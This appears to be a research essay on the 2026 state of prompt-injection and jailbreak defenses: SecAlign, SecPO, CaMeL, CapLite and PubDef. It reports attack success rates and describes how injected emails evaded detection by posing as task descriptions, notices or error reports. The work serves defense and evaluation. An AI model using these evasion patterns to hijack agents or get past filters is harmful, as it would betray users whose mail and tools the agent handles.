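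This only partly conflicts with the dissertation, in which Sitawarin prefers to study realistic threats. Sitawarin's search attack used the system's outputs but not the model's parameters, which is close to the access that the dissertation considers normal for outsiders. The free attempts and detailed feedback are harder to defend as realistic. They make sense for testing a designer's claim, but someone estimating the risk to users would have to discount them.

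### Did testing become stricter in 2026?

Chen and colleagues, who designed Meta SecAlign, have accepted the result. They write in the revised version of their paper that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. Some of them then worked with Sitawarin on a successor, described in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). *SecPO* gives Sitawarin's affiliation as Anthropic, with the work done at Google DeepMind.

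They attribute Meta SecAlign's failure partly to its simple training attacks and partly to its training objective. The objective kept the new model close to the original one, even on inputs containing an attack, where the original model behaves badly. SecPO instead minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{0}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}-\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{0}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right)$$

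Here *x*<sub>inj</sub> is an input with a planted instruction, and *x*<sub>clean</sub> is the same input without it. The answer to the user's request is *y<sub>w</sub>*, and the answer to the planted instruction is *y<sub>l</sub>*. The model in training assigns these answers the probabilities *π<sub>θ</sub>*, and the original model assigns them *π*<sub>0</sub>. The constant *β* controls the strength of the comparison, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In SecPO, the model in training reads *x*<sub>inj</sub> while the original model reads *x*<sub>clean</sub>. Meta SecAlign's objective is the same except that both models read *x*<sub>inj</sub>.

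SecPO also trains the model on strong attacks, each the best of 240 that software generates against it. This follows the advice of Nasr and colleagues, who point out that adversarial training on images worked only when the attacks were optimised during training. Chen and colleagues then tested SecPO with the attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*. With 800 attempts per task, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks against SecPO and 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. These improvements are large, but SecPO's designers ran the tests themselves, and outsiders have had only since October 2026 to look for a better attack.

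An adaptive attack can still be a weak test of a defense. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried three levels of attack on a model trained with Meta SecAlign. Fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack only 5.5%. An attacking model trained to break the defense succeeded 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against an undefended model (97.9%). Their own defense reduced the success rate of this third kind of attack to 9.0%.

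This may explain why some researchers find a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate against several defenses on a small Qwen model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign did well against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Those rates are lower than the ones Sitawarin's search achieved, but the models and attacks were different, and a low success rate for one attack doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

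Other new tests are only partly stricter. *MINE* (2026), which presents a method for removing planted instructions from documents, tests it against an attack built with full knowledge of the algorithm. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. This is a better test than reusing an old list of attacks, but it covers only a single attack, devised by people who wanted the defense to work. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) still describes adaptive testing as limited in scope.

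One simple defense did hold. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine setups over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. When ordinary code checked the model's answers before the user saw them, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is presumably much easier than deciding whether an agent should forward an email.

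The attackers have improved too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack each of 100 tasks, with 320 attempts between them. The attacker's goal was an unrelated and often harmless tool call, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising a harmful action. The researchers thank Sitawarin, a former colleague, in the acknowledgements for earlier work that inspired the test set.

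Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood 150 attempts on 87% of the tasks and all 320 on 66%. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34% and 10%. The attacking agents in these tests also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on weaker Gemini models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A defense that looks secure today may therefore fail against a more capable attacking model, even if nobody thinks of a new kind of attack.

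Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human testing is close to its limit, because attacks from the public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But reusing old contest attacks is a static test, so it is weak evidence of what the same people could do with new ones. The swarm experiment also had Google's protections outside the model switched off. With them on, a version of the attack using a different attacking model succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash on 6 of 80 AgentDojo tasks within 25 attempts.

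### Jailbreaks

Nearly all of these 2026 results concern prompt injection, and they don't automatically apply to jailbreaks. Sitawarin has also co-written work showing that software can find jailbreaks even for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

The two jailbreak defenses among the twelve did no better than the others. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. But Nasr and colleagues tested each defense by itself, so these figures do not measure how hard it is to jailbreak a leading chatbot in 2026 with all its protections in place.

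Someone who can retrain a model may not need a jailbreak, since training on harmful examples can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Zloczower (2026) and three co-authors surveyed 15 defenses against such training and found that researchers had again tested them largely on fixed attacks. The defenses shared a weakness that an adaptive attack exploited. They hid the path to the harmful behaviour but left the behaviour in the model, which recalls the obfuscated gradients of 2018.

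Since no defense has stopped every jailbreak, Peng, Michael and colleagues suggest that developers instead watch for new ones and quickly block the whole class after seeing a few examples. This reduces the attacker's advantage of moving second, because the defender can move again. It would do little against a jailbreak that causes serious harm the first time it works.

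## Why does Sitawarin want both trained models and protective system design?

Sitawarin wants both because neither has been enough by itself and each can cover some of the other's gaps. The dissertation's argument for this is mostly about image classifiers.

Sitawarin points out that a model trained to withstand attackers with white-box access would need no other protection, since weaker attackers would fail too. Training is still far from producing such a model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network with 26 million parameters reached 85% accuracy on ordinary images and 51% under the strongest white-box attack. With a network ten times larger and a thousand times more training data, other researchers raised these figures only to 93% and 71%. Sitawarin thinks practical systems generally need at least 99%. Adversarial training can also cost about five times as much as ordinary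 training, even before it is scaled up.

Transfer attacks expose a different weakness in system-level defenses. A company can keep its model's parameters secret, watch for suspicious use and limit queries, even to one per attacker. But a transfer attack needs only one query, because the attacker prepares the input on a public model. Sitawarin writes that a simple transfer attack can reduce the accuracy of any undefended model to 0%.

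But real services rarely give outsiders white-box access, so they don't have to withstand attackers who have it. Sitawarin concludes that engineers should design the two kinds of defense together. The system keeps out the attackers it can, and the developer trains the model against the remaining attacks, which is much easier than training it to resist every attack.

### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tried this on image classifiers in *PubDef*, which became a chapter of the dissertation. They assume that the company keeps its model secret and blocks repeated probing. The attacker can download public models built for the same task, use a known method to alter an image so that it fools one of them, and submit the result, but can't train a new model. These assumptions suit uses such as malware detection, where a single failure may expose the attacker.

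Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method. Suppose the defender trains a separate model against each possible pick and chooses among these models at random. The highest average accuracy the defender can guarantee is

$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\min_{\pi_A}\;\pi_D^{\top} R\,\pi_A$$

where *R* is a table of each defending model's accuracy against each attack, and *π<sub>D</sub>* and *π<sub>A</sub>* are the probabilities with which the defender and attacker make their choices. In an example with four public models and one attack method, the answer was 73%.

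Training a single model against all the attacks worked better. The defender minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big]$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the image as altered by attack *i*, *π<sub>i</sub>* is the weight given to that attack, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary adversarial training. With equal weights, this one model scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategy in this version of the game, so the researchers used rules of thumb. The altered images come from public models and do not depend on the model in training, so the defender can prepare them once. A typical training run takes about half as long as standard adversarial training.

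The defender must also choose which public models to train against, and how those models were trained mattered most. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups by training method: ordinary, two kinds of adversarial, and training to cope with corrupted images. They trained against one model from each group, or from each of three groups where public models were scarce. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by about 32 percentage points, while using all 24 public models raised it by only about one.

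The test combined the 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gives 264 attacks. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on ordinary images, followed by accuracy under the most successful of the 264 attacks.

| Images | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
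| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef did much better under attack than standard adversarial training and lost far less accuracy on ordinary inputs, although its training had covered at most four of the 264 attacks. The test scored each model on the attack that hurt it most, which favours the attacker, who in practice would have to guess which attack to use. But the 264 attacks were a fixed, ready-made list, which falls short of the standard that Sitawarin later helped to set. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks built from several public models, which were no more effective, and left more sophisticated ones to later research.

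PubDef leaves several attacks uncovered. An attacker with white-box access can reduce its accuracy to 0%, a well-funded attacker could train a private model to practise on, and the defense protects only against small changes to pixels. An attacker could also use 1,000 queries to lower its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. To counter this query attack, the researchers used a system-level defense that adds random noise to every input. The noise raised accuracy under the attack to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin notes in the dissertation that an adaptive attacker may be able to get around such noise.

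PubDef is the main basis for Sitawarin's conclusion that a "reasonably" secure system may be closer than most researchers believe. Much of their pessimism came from trying to stop attackers with white-box access. When Sitawarin and colleagues stopped defending against those attackers, they gained about 20 points of accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. In the dissertation's introduction, Sitawarin describes robustness in this setting as near-perfect, which is hard to reconcile with 63% accuracy under attack on ImageNet or with Sitawarin's own standard of 99%.

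### From classifiers to agents

The argument applies only partly to agents. Companies usually keep the parameters of their best models secret, as PubDef requires. But limits on queries protect the mail agent less, because the stranger can practise on another account and the victim's account may receive only one hostile message. Developers also have no short list of attacks to train against, since an email can contain any text.

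The dissertation's last study describes an automated jailbreak that used a public model to guide its queries to a commercial language model. The jailbreak succeeded more than 80% of the time at little cost. PubDef's threat model excludes attacks like this one, which depend on repeated queries.

The premise that training against attacks makes a model less useful is also weaker for language models, because Shi and colleagues found that Gemini could be trained this way without becoming noticeably less useful. They still call such training "necessary but not sufficient", because nobody can list every possible attack. They also tested Gemini with the same attack programs they used to train it, so they can't say how well it resists other methods. They think filters outside the model can't replace this training, because filters don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

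They therefore recommend defenses at every layer, from the model through the application to the hardware. Getting past several layers takes more skill and money, and an attacker may have to use methods that are easier to detect. Dziemian and colleagues also call for protection beyond training, because some attacks in their public contest worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families.

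Layers of defense help most when they fail on different messages. If both the agent and its filter are language models, one well-written malicious email may get past both.

### Cleaning the incoming text

*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes Soft Instruction Control, a defense that tries to make that harder. Before the agent reads an email, software adds a harmless dummy instruction to it. A language model then rewrites the text, replacing every instruction it finds with a placeholder. If the dummy instruction is still there, the rewriting has failed and the agent stops. Otherwise a model checks for remaining instructions, and the agent stops if the model finds any. The software can repeat the rewriting several times and check the text piece by piece, but one rewrite without the piece-by-piece check was enough in the main tests.

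In the inbox example, the rewriting should remove the stranger's demand so that the agent can summarise the rest. If the stranger persuades the rewriting model to leave instructions in place, the dummy instruction will probably survive too and reveal the attack.

No fixed attack from AgentDojo succeeded against this defense on any of four models. Walter and colleagues then used Sitawarin's adaptive search attack, which succeeded 15% of the time, less than a third of its rate against PIGuard. That is the rate for the strongest attack they tried, so a stronger one could succeed more often, even though they call this a worst-case analysis.

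The successful messages mostly avoided giving orders. Some looked like a description of a task already under way, others like an official notice or an error report that called for a next step. A system that looks for commands can miss all of these. The rewriting can also damage legitimate mail. When it turned a request to pay a bill into a remark that payment was possible, some agents failed to pay. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 56% of ordinary tasks under the rewriting, compared with 79% under PromptGuard, a filter that let through up to 26% of the fixed attacks. Walter and colleagues also did not count attacks that only make the agent stop, so a stranger might still block someone's mail summary.

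### Code around a fallible model

Soft Instruction Control is a looser version of an idea from CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design whose inventors include several of Sitawarin's co-authors. CaMeL is built on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so it uses ordinary code to limit what a fooled model can do. This approach is the main alternative to the view that the model itself must be robust.

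As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first, the planner, sees the user's request but never the mail. Asked for a summary, it writes a short program that fetches the unread messages, has them summarised and shows the result. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the messages to the second model, which is quarantined and cannot call tools. The stranger's demand reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model obeys, it can only return text, and the program has no step that forwards mail.

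A harder case is a request to send a file to the address in a colleague's latest message. The program must take the address from untrusted mail, where a stranger may have supplied a false one. CaMeL therefore labels data by origin and checks every tool call against a security policy, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). A policy might allow a calendar invitation only if the user trusts everyone invited.

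The design guarantees that only the planner decides which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, but the information passing through the program can still be false, so the stranger could still make the summary misleading. The policies have gaps too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes strong guarantees about the flow of information difficult. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as "temporally local", meaning roughly that they judge single steps rather than the whole task.

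Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several prompting and filtering defenses, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. But Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 open models, most of them small, and found that it completed only 25% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59% for undefended agents. With one model, 68% of runs produced no working program. CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task as an undefended agent. However, only 20 of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single small model.

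AgentDojo may make fixed plans look more practical than they are. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy midway. In real work, even a missing piece of software can make a fixed plan fail. But if the agent can revise its plan based on what it reads, attackers can try to influence the revision.

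Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen show the problem clearly. Their plans have to anticipate what might appear, so Foerster and colleagues had the planner write programs with many branches. These averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still could not add steps, but a fake pop-up or slightly altered pixels could deceive the model that looks at the screen and send the program down a harmful branch. Policies help little because the same click can do different things. The altered pixels are adversarial examples of the kind Sitawarin studied in image classifiers.

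### Stricter rules in CapLite

The security of such designs also depends on who writes the rules. Progent, another system that enforces rules in code, has the agent's model write the policy and update it during the task. Xu and colleagues found that 676 of the same 13,935 attacks succeeded against it. Within one family of models, the success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports more favourable results for this approach, with success rates of 4.2% for fixed attacks and 2.6% for adaptive ones. It calls the result preliminary and leaves the same test of CaMeL for later.

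CapLite, the system Xu and colleagues propose, doesn't let a model write any rules. Before reading any mail, a model lists the actions that will change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. Code then allows an action only if each recipient, amount, object or web address in it matches a value that the user stated or later confirmed. A request for a summary involves no such action, so the stranger cannot get anything forwarded. If the user asks the agent to send a file to "my accountant" and the address appears only in an email, CapLite must ask the user to confirm it.

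None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. Nearly all of these attacks, and those in further tests, were ready-made. That is less of a weakness here than it would be in testing a filter, because CapLite's guarantee holds whatever instructions the model follows. The guarantee does depend on the code correctly sorting tools and values by their names and descriptions. The researchers checked this sorting on all 74 tools in AgentDojo, the only benchmark they used.

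Under attack, CapLite completed 29% of the users' tasks, about the same as CaMeL (27%) and well below undefended agents (50%). In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the plan had left out a necessary action. CapLite also doesn't protect the wording of messages, the agent's final answer or the dates of events and payments. If the user asks for a reply to a colleague, the stranger can't change the recipient but might still influence the reply's content.

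### Does the model still have to be robust?

The 2026 results weaken Sitawarin's claim that system design alone cannot be enough, because for some harms it is. His argument came from image classifiers, whose only output is a label, so a wrong label is already a successful attack. An agent usually does harm by taking an action, and code can check the action first. For example, CapLite can stop a payment to a stranger even if the model is completely fooled.

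The claim is stronger when the harm comes from what the model writes or perceives, such as a false summary or a fake button, or when the agent has to change its plan because of what it reads. A more robust model might also allow looser rules. When Xu and colleagues removed CapLite's final check, the agent's task completion rate under attack rose by 3.5 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks got through.

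Xiang and colleagues propose dividing the work between model and system much as the dissertation does. They think models will have to make some security decisions, such as whether a change of plan is malicious. In their view, the system should show the model only a little structured information and let it decide only that question. Developers would then have to make the model robust only for these narrow tasks, which should be easier than making it resist every possible email.

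These designs do not address jailbreaks, where the harm is in the text the model writes and there may be no tool call for code to block.
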